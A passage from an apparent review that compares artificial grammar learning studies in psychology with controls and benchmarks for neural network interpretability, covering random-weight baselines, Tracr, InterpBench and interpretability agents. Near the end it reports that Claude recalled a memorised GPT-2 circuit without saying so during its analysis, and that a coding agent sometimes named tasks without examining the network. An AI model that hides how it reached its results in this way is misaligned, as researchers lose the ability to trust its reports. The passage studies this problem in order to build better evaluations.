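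Suppose people's preferences before training make them accept 50 + b per cent of the A strings and 50 − b per cent of the B strings, and that training adds L points to each group's score. The group trained on A scores 50 + L + b and the group trained on B scores 50 + L − b. The average of the two scores is 50 + L, so the preference cancels out.

This still assumes that both groups keep the preference to the same degree. If b is 10 and only the group trained on B loses the preference, the groups score 60 and 50 even if nobody learns anything about the grammars, and the average of 55 looks like learning. But two trained groups are more likely to keep similar preferences than a trained and an untrained group. Perruchet and Reber called the design more elegant than their own proposal, though harder to set up.

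Redington and Chater also wanted an untrained group, to check how easily people can tell the two kinds of string apart without training. They would accept evidence of learning only if trained people beat both the untrained group and chance. Dienes and Altmann's experiment had no untrained group.

In a crossover design, it is also hard to write two grammars whose strings differ by only one letter in one position, so the test strings usually differ in many fragments. A crossover can therefore show that people learned something from their own training strings, but usually not whether they learned rules or fragments. Hamrick and Sachs (2017), in *Establishing Evidence of Learning in Experiments Employing Artificial Linguistic Systems*, concluded that chance, untrained groups and trained control groups can each involve unwarranted assumptions, and advised researchers to combine these baselines.

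### Interpreting networks that have learned nothing

Every network starts with random weights, so an untrained control is easy to obtain. The researcher applies the same interpretability method to the trained and untrained networks and checks whether the results differ.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to about 7 billion weights, and trained separate autoencoders on five versions of each model:

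- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before training
- a model with every weight replaced by a random number, keeping the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix
- the same, but with the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for each token (a word or piece of a word)
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, every time the token appeared

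They then sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model was given passages in which a feature was active and wrote a description of the feature. It was then given passages with some tokens marked, and used the description to predict whether those were the tokens that activated the feature. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise version stayed near chance. In the smallest model, however, the randomised versions scored relatively low, which agrees with Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores separate trained from random one-layer transformers.

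The noise version suggests that random networks do so well because their weights still turn the same token into similar numbers each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature for it. Fresh noise gives the token unrelated numbers each time it appears. In the untrained model, one feature was active on "trainers" and another on "papers", and such features are easy to describe.

The features themselves did differ. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of the trained model but not of the randomised models. Only the trained model had features that were active on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that the average description score can fail to show what autoencoders find in trained models beyond what they find in randomised ones.

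*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, includes a follow-up comparing trained and random versions of the one-billion-weight Pythia model. The trained model scored better on most measures, though only slightly better on description scores. Its clearest advantages were in sparse probing, which predicts a concept from a few features, and spurious correlation removal. The random model scored better on targeted probe perturbation. But Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation too unreliable to use, so sparse probing is the main evidence for a large difference.

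Other measures may better separate trained models from random ones. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also reports high description scores on a randomly initialised GPT-2, but retraining the autoencoder from a different random start did not produce the same features. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) instead finds features directly in a model's own dimensions. Its scores for three language models were 0.76 to 0.84 after training and 0.60 to 0.68 with random weights, and the random models yielded no coherent features.

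A researcher can also randomise the autoencoder rather than the model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) limited how far each feature's vector could move from its random starting value. These restricted autoencoders nearly matched ordinary ones on description scores (0.88 against 0.90). However, the limit left considerable room for learning. Each vector had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, so it could still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a direction at right angles to its start. When they froze the vectors, the share of variance that one type of autoencoder could reconstruct fell from 0.85 to 0.58. In a test that edits facts through the features, scores for another type fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6. Sparse probing accuracy hardly changed, so it is the measure most clearly in doubt, including as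 evidence in the *SAEBench* comparison.

### Controls for probes

The same worry arose earlier with probes. A probe that labels words as nouns or verbs might read the label from the activations, or it might memorise a label for each word. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to distinguish these cases. They gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorising. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task, which is a difference score like L = E − C. The control accuracy measures how much a probe *could* memorise, but a probe that can easily read the real labels from the activations may not need to memorise them.

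Control tasks change the labels, but many current studies change the network instead. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) tests probes on a network trained to build promising molecules. On 32,054 molecules, the probes predicted drug-likeness with a score of 0.586 from the trained network and 0.581 from an untrained one. For every property tested, the untrained network came within 0.036 of the trained one or did better. Only the trained network could generate good molecules, so training had clearly changed something, but the study concludes that these probes can't detect what it was.

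Sometimes the prior preferences belong to the interpreter. In *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), the language model Claude examines a small network's weights and tries to name the task it was trained on. The researchers include some untrained networks and always allow "untrained" as an answer. If Claude confidently names a task for an untrained network, the answer must come from Claude's own expectations.

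### Does subtraction mislead with networks too?

Some studies subtract the score of a network with random weights from the trained network's score. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) does this for models of brain recordings. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, one pretrained model scored 0.767 at distinguishing two kinds of dementia, compared with 0.574 for random weights, a gain of 0.193. Another scored 0.836 at distinguishing Alzheimer's patients from healthy people, compared with 0.835 for random weights. The first result is good evidence that pretraining helped. The second gives no evidence of a benefit, though the two networks could still supply different information.

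Reber and Perruchet's objection applies here. A probe that predicts whether a string from Reber and Allen's grammar could end at the current letter might score 80 per cent on a random network, because the current letter is a useful clue, and 100 per cent on a trained network that tracks the grammar's states. The difference is then 20 points. If the current letter were less informative in the test strings, the random network might score only 60 per cent, and the difference would double without any change in the trained network.

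Heap and colleagues' results fit this picture. The trained and random models had similar average scores but partly different features, just as two groups of people can both score 60 per cent for different reasons. But some of what a random network provides probably survives training, since trained models also have features for single tokens. None of these studies tests additivity directly. Researchers would have to check, item by item, whether a method succeeds on the trained network for the same reasons as on the random one, as Reber and Perruchet did with their regressions.

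The comparison also depends on which random network is used. In Heap and colleagues' study, models whose weights were re-randomised at the scale of the trained weights resembled the trained model more than the original untrained model did. As with the choice between random and scrambled study strings, the researcher has to decide which properties the control should keep.

A random network can still serve as a hurdle, without any subtraction. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends applying a method to many randomised models and counting how often they do at least as well as the real one:

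p = (1 + m) / (B + 1)

Here B is the number of randomised models and m is the number that match or beat the trained model. With 19 randomised models and none as good, p is 1/20, or 0.05. Using many randomised models accounts for variation between random networks, which a single baseline can't do. But a low p only shows that the trained network is unusual on this measure, not that it learned the rule.

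A network trained on different data is often a better control than a random one. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) compares how well small language models predict people's brain responses to language. It includes random models but bases its main conclusion on comparing models trained on children's stories with models trained in the same way on computer code.

*PhysSAE* (2026) comes closer to a crossover. It studies networks that each learn to solve one physical equation. It counts a concept as learned only if the concept shows up more strongly in a network than in 95 per cent of a comparison set, which contains five untrained networks and others trained on different equations. The usual alternative, shuffling a concept's values across the inputs, was useless here because every smoothly varying concept passed easily. The stricter comparison can miss a concept that several equations require,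 because the networks trained on those equations may all learn it and then none of them will stand out.

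## How do neural networks compare with people on these tasks?

Psychologists have trained neural networks on artificial grammars since the late 1980s, mainly to find out what kind of learner could produce the same scores as people. Some researchers also examined the internal workings of these early networks, which were tiny by today's standards, and found that a network can follow a grammar perfectly without containing anything that resembles the grammar.

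### Inside a network trained on Reber's grammar

Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland (1989), in *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks*, used the grammar from Reber's first experiments:

| State | Arrows leaving it |
|---|---|
| Start | T to 1; P to 2 |
| 1 | S back to 1; X to 3 |
| 2 | T back to 2; V to 4 |
| 3 | X to 2; S to 5 |
| 4 | P to 3; V to 5 |
| 5 | None (the string ends) |

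Each letter labels two arrows that lead to different states, so the current letter alone doesn't determine what may come next. The researchers trained a simple recurrent network, which reads a string one letter at a time and predicts the next letter. The network has a layer of hidden units between its input and output. At each step it copies their activations and uses the copy as extra input at the next step, when the copy is its only memory of the earlier letters.

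The network had three hidden units and trained on 60,000 strings, which a program generated by choosing at random between the two arrows leaving each state. After every letter, the training procedure compared the network's prediction with the next letter and adjusted the connections to reduce the error.

A string counted as accepted if the network gave each next letter an activation above 0.3. Of 70,000 random letter sequences, the network accepted the 0.3 per cent that were grammatical and rejected the rest. It also accepted all 20,000 test strings from the grammar and made no mistakes on strings longer than 100 letters.

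These tests are weaker evidence than they seem. The grammar allows only 43 strings of up to eight letters, and choosing arrows at random produces one of these about 82 per cent of the time. Even the rarest should have occurred more than 200 times in training, so most of the 20,000 grammatical strings had already appeared there. The very long strings were new, but in this grammar, as in Reber and Allen's, the last two symbols always determine what may come next, so a network that had learned only what can follow each pair would have passed every test.

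Cleeremans and colleagues also recorded the hidden units' activations after each letter in a small sample of strings and used a program to group similar patterns. The groups matched the states of the grammar. *Graded State Machines* (Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland, 1991), a longer paper on the same work, gives an example. (This is David Servan-Schreiber, not Emile Servan-Schreiber, who worked on competitive chunking.) After the first X in TXXVV, which leads to state 3, the network predicted S or X, with activations of 0.44 and 0.37. After the second X, which leads to state 2, it predicted T or V, with activations of 0.50 and 0.55.

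Servan-Schreiber and colleagues ran an early interpretability study on a synthetic language. They knew the grammar, trained a network on its strings and compared the activations with the grammar's states. How well the two matched depended on the size of the network. A network with 15 hidden units predicted just as well, but its activation patterns for states 1, 2 and 3 each split into separate groups, depending on which arrow the string had followed into the state. Only states 4 and 5 kept a single group each, and state 4 could not have split, because only one arrow leads to it. The researchers call the neat match "rather the exception than the rule".

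Apart from states 1 and 3, which both allow S or X, every state in the grammar allows a different set of next symbols. Any network that groups its activations by the symbols it is about to predict will therefore come close to grouping them by state, which makes the match between activation groups and states less surprising. States 1 and 3 are more informative, because a network has to separate them to predict the symbol after next correctly. Some networks with three hidden units did not separate them and could not tell the first X in a string from the second.

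In another experiment, a network with 15 hidden units learned a length limit from its training strings that isn't in the grammar. It went through 21 of the 43 short strings 2,000 times, and none of those 21 had more than eight letters. After TSSXXV it predicted either P or V, but after TSSSXXV it predicted almost only V. Both beginnings lead to state 4, where the grammar allows both letters, but a string that continues from TSSSXXV with P needs at least nine letters. The network also generalised well to the 22 strings kept back for testing. In 165 predictions, it included a wrong letter ten times and left out a possible one ten times.

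Long-distance dependencies were much harder for these networks to learn. Cleeremans and colleagues trained one on a grammar in which the first letter determined the last and the material between them was the same whichever letter came first. After 2.4 million letters, the network could not predict the last letter. When the first letter slightly changed the probabilities in the middle, the network predicted 67 per cent of last letters correctly. People who only memorised strings also failed on the biconditional grammar, in which linked letters are four places apart. A transformer's attention can read earlier positions directly, so neither failure is a reason to expect that distance alone will prevent a transformer from learning a dependency.

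### Do people and networks find the same strings hard?

Dienes (1992), in *Connectionist and Memory-Array Models of Artificial Grammar Learning*, compared models with people string by string, because two learners can both judge 63 per cent of strings correctly but be right about different ones. The data came from 132 people in two laboratories, who had all studied 20 strings from Reber and Allen's grammar and judged the same 50 test strings. The strings' order of difficulty was fairly stable between the laboratories, with correlations of 0.68 for grammatical strings and 0.59 for ungrammatical ones.

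Most of the models were autoassociators. An autoassociator is a network that tries to reproduce each feature of a string, such as "T in third place", from the string's other features. The better it reproduces a test string, the more likely it is to accept it. Dienes built 16 versions by combining four choices, of which two mattered most. One was the learning rule. Under the Hebb rule, a connection grows whenever two features occur together. Under the delta rule, it changes only as far as the prediction was wrong:

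change in connection = r × (actual value − predicted value) × value of the predicting feature

r is a learning rate. The connection hardly changes if other features already predict a letter well, no matter how often the features occur together. The other choice was whether the network predicted each letter from the whole string or only from earlier letters.

Dienes also tested nine memory models, most of which store all the study strings and compare each test string with them. For each kind of model, the table gives the correlation between how difficult the strings were for the model and for people. A correlation had to reach 0.34 to count as reliable.

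| Model | Grammatical strings | Ungrammatical strings |
|---|---|---|
| Delta rule, whole string (fully trained) | 0.56 to 0.69 | 0.38 to 0.53 |
| Delta rule, earlier letters only (fully trained) | −0.17 to 0.02 | 0.12 to 0.34 |
| Hebb rule | −0.29 to −0.06 | −0.14 to 0.54 |
| Stored strings (the four versions that were accurate enough) | −0.14 to −0.08 | 0.17 to 0.43 |

Only the delta rule with the whole string matched people on both kinds. This is evidence against the simpler versions of Brooks's exemplar account, since models that stored every study string could reach people's accuracy but could not predict which grammatical strings people would get wrong. Left-to-right prediction also failed, which matters because recurrent networks and most language models predict in that direction. People saw whole strings at once and could use later letters to judge earlier ones. But these autoassociators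 had no hidden units, so a larger left-to-right network might do better.

Dienes also worked out what the successful models had learned. A version that represents only single letters can subtract one study string from another and add the remainder to a third. For example, removing MTV from MTVRX leaves RX in fourth and fifth place, and adding this to VXM gives VXMRX, which the model would accept although it is ungrammatical. Versions that also represented letter pairs avoided such errors with this grammar. For these versions, 13 of the 25 grammatical test strings could be formed by combining study strings in this way, and 11 of those were among the 13 that people found easiest. One could describe what the network learned as an incomplete set of rules, although the network contains only connection strengths.

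An earlier thesis, *Implicit Concept Formation* (Dienes, 1990), reports that these models could also identify which letters may follow a given beginning, as people can, but could not account for people's success with new letters.

### Giving both the same amount of practice

Comparisons between people and networks have rarely given them equal practice. Alamia, Gauducheau and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing feedforward and recurrent neural network architectures with human behavior*, list earlier studies that trained networks on about 1,000 to millions of strings, counting repetitions. In their own experiment, 56 people judged 480 strings and were told after each answer whether they were right. The networks trained on 500 strings, using each string once.

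Two of the four grammars, A and B, were finite-state, and A was the simpler. In the other two, each letter in the first half of a string had a partner in the second half, such as T for P and H for N. After PPN, one grammar required the partners in reverse order (HTT), and the other required them in the same order (TTH), as the biconditional grammar does.

People learned all four grammars. Nobody could state the rules of A or B. Three people worked out the rules of each of the other two, but those who didn't also improved. Johnstone and Shanks's memorisers, by contrast, failed. The feedback may have helped people learn, and so may the structure of the strings. Some strings had only four letters, so linked letters were just two places apart, and in the reversed grammar the two middle letters are always partners. Familiar fragments could therefore have helped people judge some strings.

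The researchers compared recurrent networks, which read one letter at a time, with feedforward networks, which receive the whole string at once. They tried 120 combinations of depth and learning rate at each of four sizes and picked the networks whose final accuracy was closest to people's. Then they compared these networks' progress from 100 to 500 strings with people's. Recurrent networks were closer to people on three grammars. On grammar B, neither kind of network differed reliably from people.

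Part of this agreement arises because the researchers selected the networks for their similarity to people. The feedforward networks went through the same selection and still fell short on three grammars, so the difference between recurrent and feedforward networks is better evidence. But Alamia and colleagues compared accuracy by amount of practice and string length, not string by string as Dienes had. They also suggest that recurrent networks model explicit learning and feedforward networks model implicit learning, because the recurrent advantage was larger for simpler grammars and people knew more about grammar A than about grammar B. This is speculative, since the human results cover only two finite-state grammars.

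### Language models as participants

Today's language models can do these experiments without further training because they can learn a pattern from examples in the prompt. Ma and Xu (2025), in *Implicit In-Context Learning*, ran three published experiments on two OpenAI models, gpt-4o and o3-mini. Much stronger models have since replaced both, so the failures of these two are weak evidence about current systems.

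One experiment used grammars A and B from the study by Alamia and colleagues, with 120 strings instead of 480. Like people, both models improved with feedback and did better on A than on B. This was the closest agreement between models and people. But each ungrammatical string differed from a grammatical one by a single letter, so both people and models could have relied on familiar fragments.

In another experiment, learners were given invented nouns. Some formed the plural with *-ka*, and each of the others had its own ending. The learners then had to supply plurals for new nouns.

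| Use of *-ka* for new nouns | Five of nine nouns regular | Three of nine nouns regular |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 65% | 52% |
| Children | 92% | 17% |
| o3-mini | 76% | 57% |
| gpt-4o | 42% | 5% |

Like the adults, o3-mini used the ending about as often as it had occurred in the examples. The other model's use of the ending depended strongly on whether most nouns were regular, as the children's did, but it used the ending much less often than the children had.

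The models did worst with a language in which certain marker words had to come before certain content words. People learned the word order quickly and then, more slowly, which marker went with which words. Frequent markers helped them learn these pairings. Neither model improved during the test or benefited from frequent markers. The gpt-4o model accepted only about 60 per cent of grammatical sentences, and o3-mini rejected nearly everything.

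Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, compared learning from a prompt with further training, which changes the weights. They gave 18 open models strings from invented context-free languages and checked whether the models assigned higher probabilities to new grammatical strings than to strings with one random edit. After training on enough strings, such as 512, every model scored above 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With up to 32 examples in the prompt, the averages for different model families ranged from 0.59 to 0.78. A random edit usually creates unfamiliar fragments, so a model could get a near-perfect score without having learned the grammar.

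### How much practice changes the lesson

People usually study a few dozen strings for a few minutes. Their tendency to learn mostly pairs and triples of letters may reflect this brief exposure, so it is a poor guide to what a transformer will learn from millions of strings.

However, choosing test strings carefully matters even more for networks. A network with that much practice can learn much longer and rarer fragments than people can, and balancing pairs and triples won't remove those cues. Researchers also have to check that the test strings weren't in the training data. A small grammar may have hardly any unused strings left. Reber's grammar, for example, has only 43 short strings.

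### Copying a learner

A network's most useful advantage over a person is that it can be trained again from the same starting point. Cho, Szkudlarek and colleagues (2011) used this in *An Artificial Grammar Investigation into the Mental Encoding of Syntactic Structure*. Learners predicted which of four boxes would change colour next. The basic sequence was 1234, and a complete sequence could appear inside another, after its first box, giving 11234234. Nested sequences became more common during one version of the training and less common during the other. Each of 44 students could do only one version, but the researchers trained each of 22 networks on both, starting from identical weights each time.

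The case for the crossover design, in which two groups learn different grammars and take the same test, is stronger with networks because both groups can start with exactly the same preferences. Experimenters cannot arrange this with people. Training can still change those preferences differently in each group, so subtracting one score from another remains risky.

Different starting weights also led to different strategies. Of the 44 trained networks, 17 mostly predicted from the current box alone, six switched between two ways of predicting, and 21 kept track of one level of nesting. Only three could handle two levels, which had not occurred in training. Averaging over all 44 would have hidden these differences, as it can hide differences between people. One trained network therefore counts as a single participant, even if a researcher runs it many times.

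Ma and Xu ran each model 15 times per grammar to match 15 people, with five runs on each of three sets of strings. All of a model's runs used the same weights, and gpt-4o was set to choose its most probable answer each time. They analyzed the runs as if each were a separate individual, which overstates how much independent evidence there is.

Researchers can also inspect and change a network's activations, so they rely less on test strings, but they still need test strings for some questions, as the network with 15 hidden units shows. Its activations differed depending on which arrow led into a state, although correct predictions depended only on the state.

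### New symbols and patterns in the prompt

People know the letter J before they enter the laboratory, but a transformer trained only on strings of M, R, T, V and X has a random, untrained embedding for it, like the recurrent network that wasn't trained on "wo". Failure on strings containing J therefore doesn't show that the transformer lacks abstract knowledge of the grammar, and the simple transfer test loses most of its value. Researchers can adapt the test by training only the new embeddings and freezing everything else, much as Altmann and Dienes did with their recurrent network. Success then shows that the frozen part can work with new symbols, but the extra training makes this a different test from the one people took.

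Large pretrained models have the opposite problem, because they already associate most symbols with something. Ghosh and colleagues wrote the same grammar in digits, Latin letters or tokens that were rare in pretraining. In the model they tested, changing the alphabet affected learning from the prompt more than changing the grammar did, and the rare tokens gave the worst results. After further training, the alphabet mattered much less. A drop in performance with new symbols may therefore come from the symbols themselves. One way to avoid old associations, described in *Transformers perform adaptive partial pooling* (2026), is to add entirely new tokens to the language model GPT-2, check that it has no expectations about them, and then train it on an artificial language.

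Learning from the prompt also strengthens Redington and Chater's objection about abstraction during the test. If a prompt contains several test strings, the model can compare them, so its success need not come from training. Researchers can prevent these comparisons by giving each string in a fresh prompt, whereas psychologists can't erase a participant's memory between questions. Fresh prompts remove the worry that untrained learners improve over the course of the test, though a model can still use repetitions within a single string.

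Researchers also can't assume that training and prompting a model produce the same knowledge. Ghosh and colleagues found that the same strings tended to be easy for trained and prompted versions of a model when both were given few examples, but this overlap shrank as the number of examples grew.

### Effort and awareness

Psychologists have to worry about tired or bored participants and about how people understand the task. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) raises the concern that people may treat such experiments as a game about language. Networks trained from scratch don't get tired or receive instructions, so experiments on them don't need controls for these problems. The wording of the instructions still matters for a prompted model. Ma and Xu's prompt for the plural task began "Let's play a game", which may affect how a model answers.

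The dispute about unconscious knowledge has no clear counterpart in networks, and most of it can be set aside when choosing a testbed. One lesson still applies, which is that a learner's account of its own method needs checking against its answers. Ma and Xu asked the models how they had judged the sentences with marker words, and in some runs o3-mini's explanation was that a correct sentence had to match one of the examples. That fits its rejection of nearly every new sentence. But the explanation came after the answers, and a model could generate a plausible explanation based on a method it hadn't used. A stronger check would use the stated rule to predict the model's answers to further sentences, as Dulany and colleagues used the marks people made on strings to predict their judgements.

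## What is known in advance in each kind of testbed?

The psychologists knew the grammar behind their strings but had to infer everything about the learner. Researchers who build testbeds for networks can choose what to know in advance. They can write the network's mechanism themselves, generate activations from features they have chosen, or train a network so that its parts are easy to interpret. This knowledge is the ground truth against which they judge an interpretability method, so it limits which claims they can check.

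| What the researcher builds | Known in advance | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Training data from a grammar | The rules behind the data | How the trained network works |
| A network whose weights carry out a written program | Which component does what | Whether trained networks work the same way |
| Activations made from chosen features | Every feature and when it is active | Whether real networks have such features |
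| A network trained to have readable units | Which units are active and what each one adds | What the units mean and how they work together |

### A known grammar and an unknown mechanism

All the human experiments belong in the first row, as do transformers trained on strings from an invented grammar. These transformers are realistic in that ordinary training produced them, but they are usually small and trained on simple languages. Researchers can check whether a transformer's predictions obey the grammar and whether its activations contain information about the grammar's states, but they have no independent record of how it makes those predictions.

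Suppose a transformer has learned Reber's original grammar, which has five numbered states, and a probe reads the correct state from its activations after every letter. The probe could succeed even if the network doesn't keep track of the states, because the last two letters are enough to determine the state. For example, TX and SX lead to state 3, while XX and PX lead to state 2. The network could use attention to fetch the previous letter and then look up what may follow the pair, without working out any state. Its activations would contain the two letters, and even a linear probe could convert them into the correct state every time.

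The probe has matched the process that generated the data, which may not be the algorithm the network uses. Its success doesn't show whether the network tracks states or looks up pairs. A grammar in which much earlier letters matter would at least rule out the lookup.

Trained networks sometimes find the solution a researcher has in mind. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, wrote programs that a transformer could run for tasks such as sorting and matching brackets. They report that training "occasionally" leads to the same solution. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) notes that, for reversing a sequence, the trained network's attention only partly matched the program's. In another task, a transformer reached 99.9 per cent accuracy and reproduced the program's attention patterns, but Weiss and colleagues had trained it to imitate those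 patterns.

### Writing the mechanism into the weights

Weiss and colleagues wrote their programs in RASP, a language they designed so that its operations correspond to parts of a transformer. An elementwise operation changes the value at each position separately, as a feed-forward network does. A select operation chooses which positions each position reads from, and an aggregate operation averages the values at those positions. Together, select and aggregate correspond to an attention head.

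One short program calculates, at each position, what fraction of the symbols so far are x:

| Step in the program | Result for the input x a c x |
|---|---|
| Mark every x with 1 and everything else with 0 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| For each position, select that position and all earlier ones | 1 position, 2 positions, 3 positions, 4 positions |
| Average the marks at the selected positions | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |

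Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built *Tracr*, a compiler that turns such programs into transformer weights. It first represents the program as a graph of operations and lists every value each operation could produce. The list is finite because the researcher limits the set of symbols and the length of the input. The compiler then translates each operation into a feed-forward block or an attention head, using designs worked out by hand. Finally, it arranges these parts in layers, gives each variable its own place in the activations and writes out the weights.

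For the program above, the activation at each position has 14 numbers. Twelve hold the input, and two hold the program's variables, the mark and the fraction. The first feed-forward block calculates the marks, and the second attention layer averages them. The first attention layer and the second feed-forward block do nothing.

This network is compiled rather than trained, so the researcher knows where each variable is stored and which component calculates it. The researcher can therefore tell when an interpretability method names the wrong attention head. The example also shows that a successful probe does not prove that the network uses the information the probe detects. The compiler reserves space for the input symbols in every layer, so a probe at any layer can tell whether the current symbol is a or c. But the program only checks whether the symbol is x, so replacing an a with a c cannot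 change the output.

But compiled models are unusually easy to read. Most of their weights are zero, and each variable has its own place in the activations, whereas trained networks seem to store many features in overlapping combinations of numbers (superposition). Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a model to turn compiled weights back into RASP. The model reproduced more than 30 per cent of the test programs exactly, and more than 70 per cent of its programs were functionally equivalent to the originals. Compiled models also contain only the components their program needs, according to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026). If so, a method that assigned every component to the circuit would be right. Language models also often make some next words slightly more likely than others, and RASP can't express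 such calculations. Lindner and colleagues therefore regard success on compiled models as a minimum requirement for a method.

They tried to make the models more realistic by training a matrix to compress the activations. The program above still worked with six numbers per position instead of 14. A compressed sorting program was also almost perfectly accurate, but its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to the original ones, even though the training penalised differences between them. It seemed to store each symbol's destination as a single number, whereas the original used a separate dimension for each possible destination. The program was therefore no longer an exact description of the network.

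### More natural weights around a known circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained new weights while keeping the circuit fixed. They took a compiled model and a new transformer with additional attention heads, and chose which components of the new transformer should do which job. They then trained the new transformer with interchange interventions, in which a network processes one input but one component's activation comes from a different input.

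Suppose the network reads x a c x, but we replace the activation of the component that marks each x with the activation it would have had for a a c x. The marks become 0, 0, 0, 1, so the output should be 0, 0, 0, 1/4. Training penalises the new network if its output after such a swap differs from the compiled model's.

An earlier version of this technique made swaps only inside the circuit, and Gupta and colleagues found that components outside it then helped compute the output. They therefore also made swaps outside the circuit and penalised any change in the output. Another penalty kept the network's answers correct when no swaps were made. They continued training until the network passed every swap test on the validation data.

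Of the collection's 86 small models, 85 come from compiled programs and one uses a simplified version of a circuit that other researchers proposed for GPT-2. The models' weights look much more like those of ordinary trained networks than compiled weights do. Gupta and colleagues also removed the components that a circuit-finding method had rejected. The resulting changes in accuracy were closer to those in ordinary networks than the changes in compiled models were.

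They used 16 of the models to compare methods for finding circuits. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, did better than subnetwork probing, which learns which components it can switch off (p ≈ 0.0004). A randomly chosen ACDC score would be higher than a randomly chosen subnetwork probing score about 74 per cent of the time. An earlier comparison on a few circuits had found no clear difference between the two. ACDC was not reliably better than edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, which estimates each connection's importance from gradients, a measure of how small changes inside the network would affect its output.

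Gradients in these models were very small, perhaps because the models were trained until every swap succeeded. Subnetwork probing and the simpler form of edge attribution patching both depend on gradients, so they may have done badly because of how Gupta and colleagues made the models. Similarly, the rare letters in Meulemans and Van der Linden's strings were a side effect of the materials that could be mistaken for a fact about the learner. The small gradients also weaken the argument that a method which fails on these simple models will fail on large ones, because the method might need something that ordinary networks have and these lack.

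Even the circuits are not certain under every test. When the researchers set components to zero instead of swapping their activations, some components outside the circuit affected the output. Many researchers distrust zeroing because it can put a network into a state that no input would produce. Still, the circuit is a reliable standard only for inputs and interventions like those used in training. Each model also performs only one small task, so the collection can't be used to test whether a method can separate many circuits that share components.

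### Scoring agents that explain circuits

A known program also lets researchers check explanations written in words. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, turned 84 of these models into a test called AgenticInterpBench. They traced each of the circuits' 163 components to a variable in the model's RASP program, then gave the component a short description and one of five labels. In the model whose program counts x's, the feed-forward block is labeled an "indicator" and the attention head an "aggregator".

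The test is for agents, meaning language models that plan and run their own experiments. An agent receives a circuit and examples of its inputs and outputs, and must explain each component and identify the overall task. Khan and colleagues ran the same agent with four language models, which stronger ones have since overtaken. Two other language model instances judged the component descriptions and the proposed tasks, and the lower score counted.

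| Language model | Correct labels | Description score (0 to 1) | Correct tasks | Code that ran without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The label scores are less impressive than they look, because an agent could probably get most labels right from the component type alone. There are 43 attention heads and 120 feed-forward blocks. The 32 aggregators and 11 "routers" add up to 43, and the other three labels, including 72 "mappers", add up to 120, so heads and blocks appear to have separate sets of labels. If so, an agent that called every head an aggregator and every block a mapper would get 64 per cent right without running an experiment. That is three points below the weakest model and 15 below the strongest.

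Agents can also name the task without studying the network. On 31 of the circuits, Khan and colleagues compared their agent with Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, with both running the same Claude model. Both got 77 per cent of the tasks right. But Claude Code tested its explanation with a causal intervention in only 15 cases, and in four it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network.

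Khan and colleagues then tested three of the language models on a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model. The researchers had worked out the roles of the circuit's ten components with their own interventions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight correctly, GPT-5.4 six and Gemini 3.1 Pro one. Gemini often credited a component with producing the answer because the answer was visible in that component's activations, although interventions showed that the component had little effect. This is the same mistake as inferring from a successful probe that a network tracks a grammar's states.

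For ordinary models, researchers often use published explanations as the standard. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) compared explanations of six circuits from an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 with those from experts. The agent seemed to do fairly well, but some of the experts' explanations were doubtful. For example, the experts had described one attention head as attending to the previous token, but in 150 samples of ordinary text, that token received the most attention only 42 per cent of the time. An agent that described this head more accurately could receive a lower score for disagreeing with the experts.

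Claude had also memorised at least one of the circuits, the GPT-2 circuit that InterpBench includes in simplified form. When asked, it listed the attention heads and their roles without running any experiments, but during the analysis it never mentioned that it recognised the circuit. Khan and colleagues left this circuit out of their benchmark for that reason.

To see how much the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with scrambled ones. Its explanations became much worse once the scrambled results made up more than 70 per cent of the mixture, so memory alone can't account for its success. Smaller proportions had little effect, but the agent may have either remembered the answers or recognised the pattern despite the noise. An agent that designed its own experiments did no better than a language model that received a fixed set of results all at once,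 but the scores covered only the final explanations, not the quality of the experiments.

Haklay and colleagues propose another measure that doesn't need expert explanations. It assumes that if two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. On four of five tasks, groupings that scored better on this measure also tended to agree more with the experts' groupings. The measure can support a claim that two heads belong in the same group, but it can't show whether a description of what they do is correct.

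### Activations generated from known features

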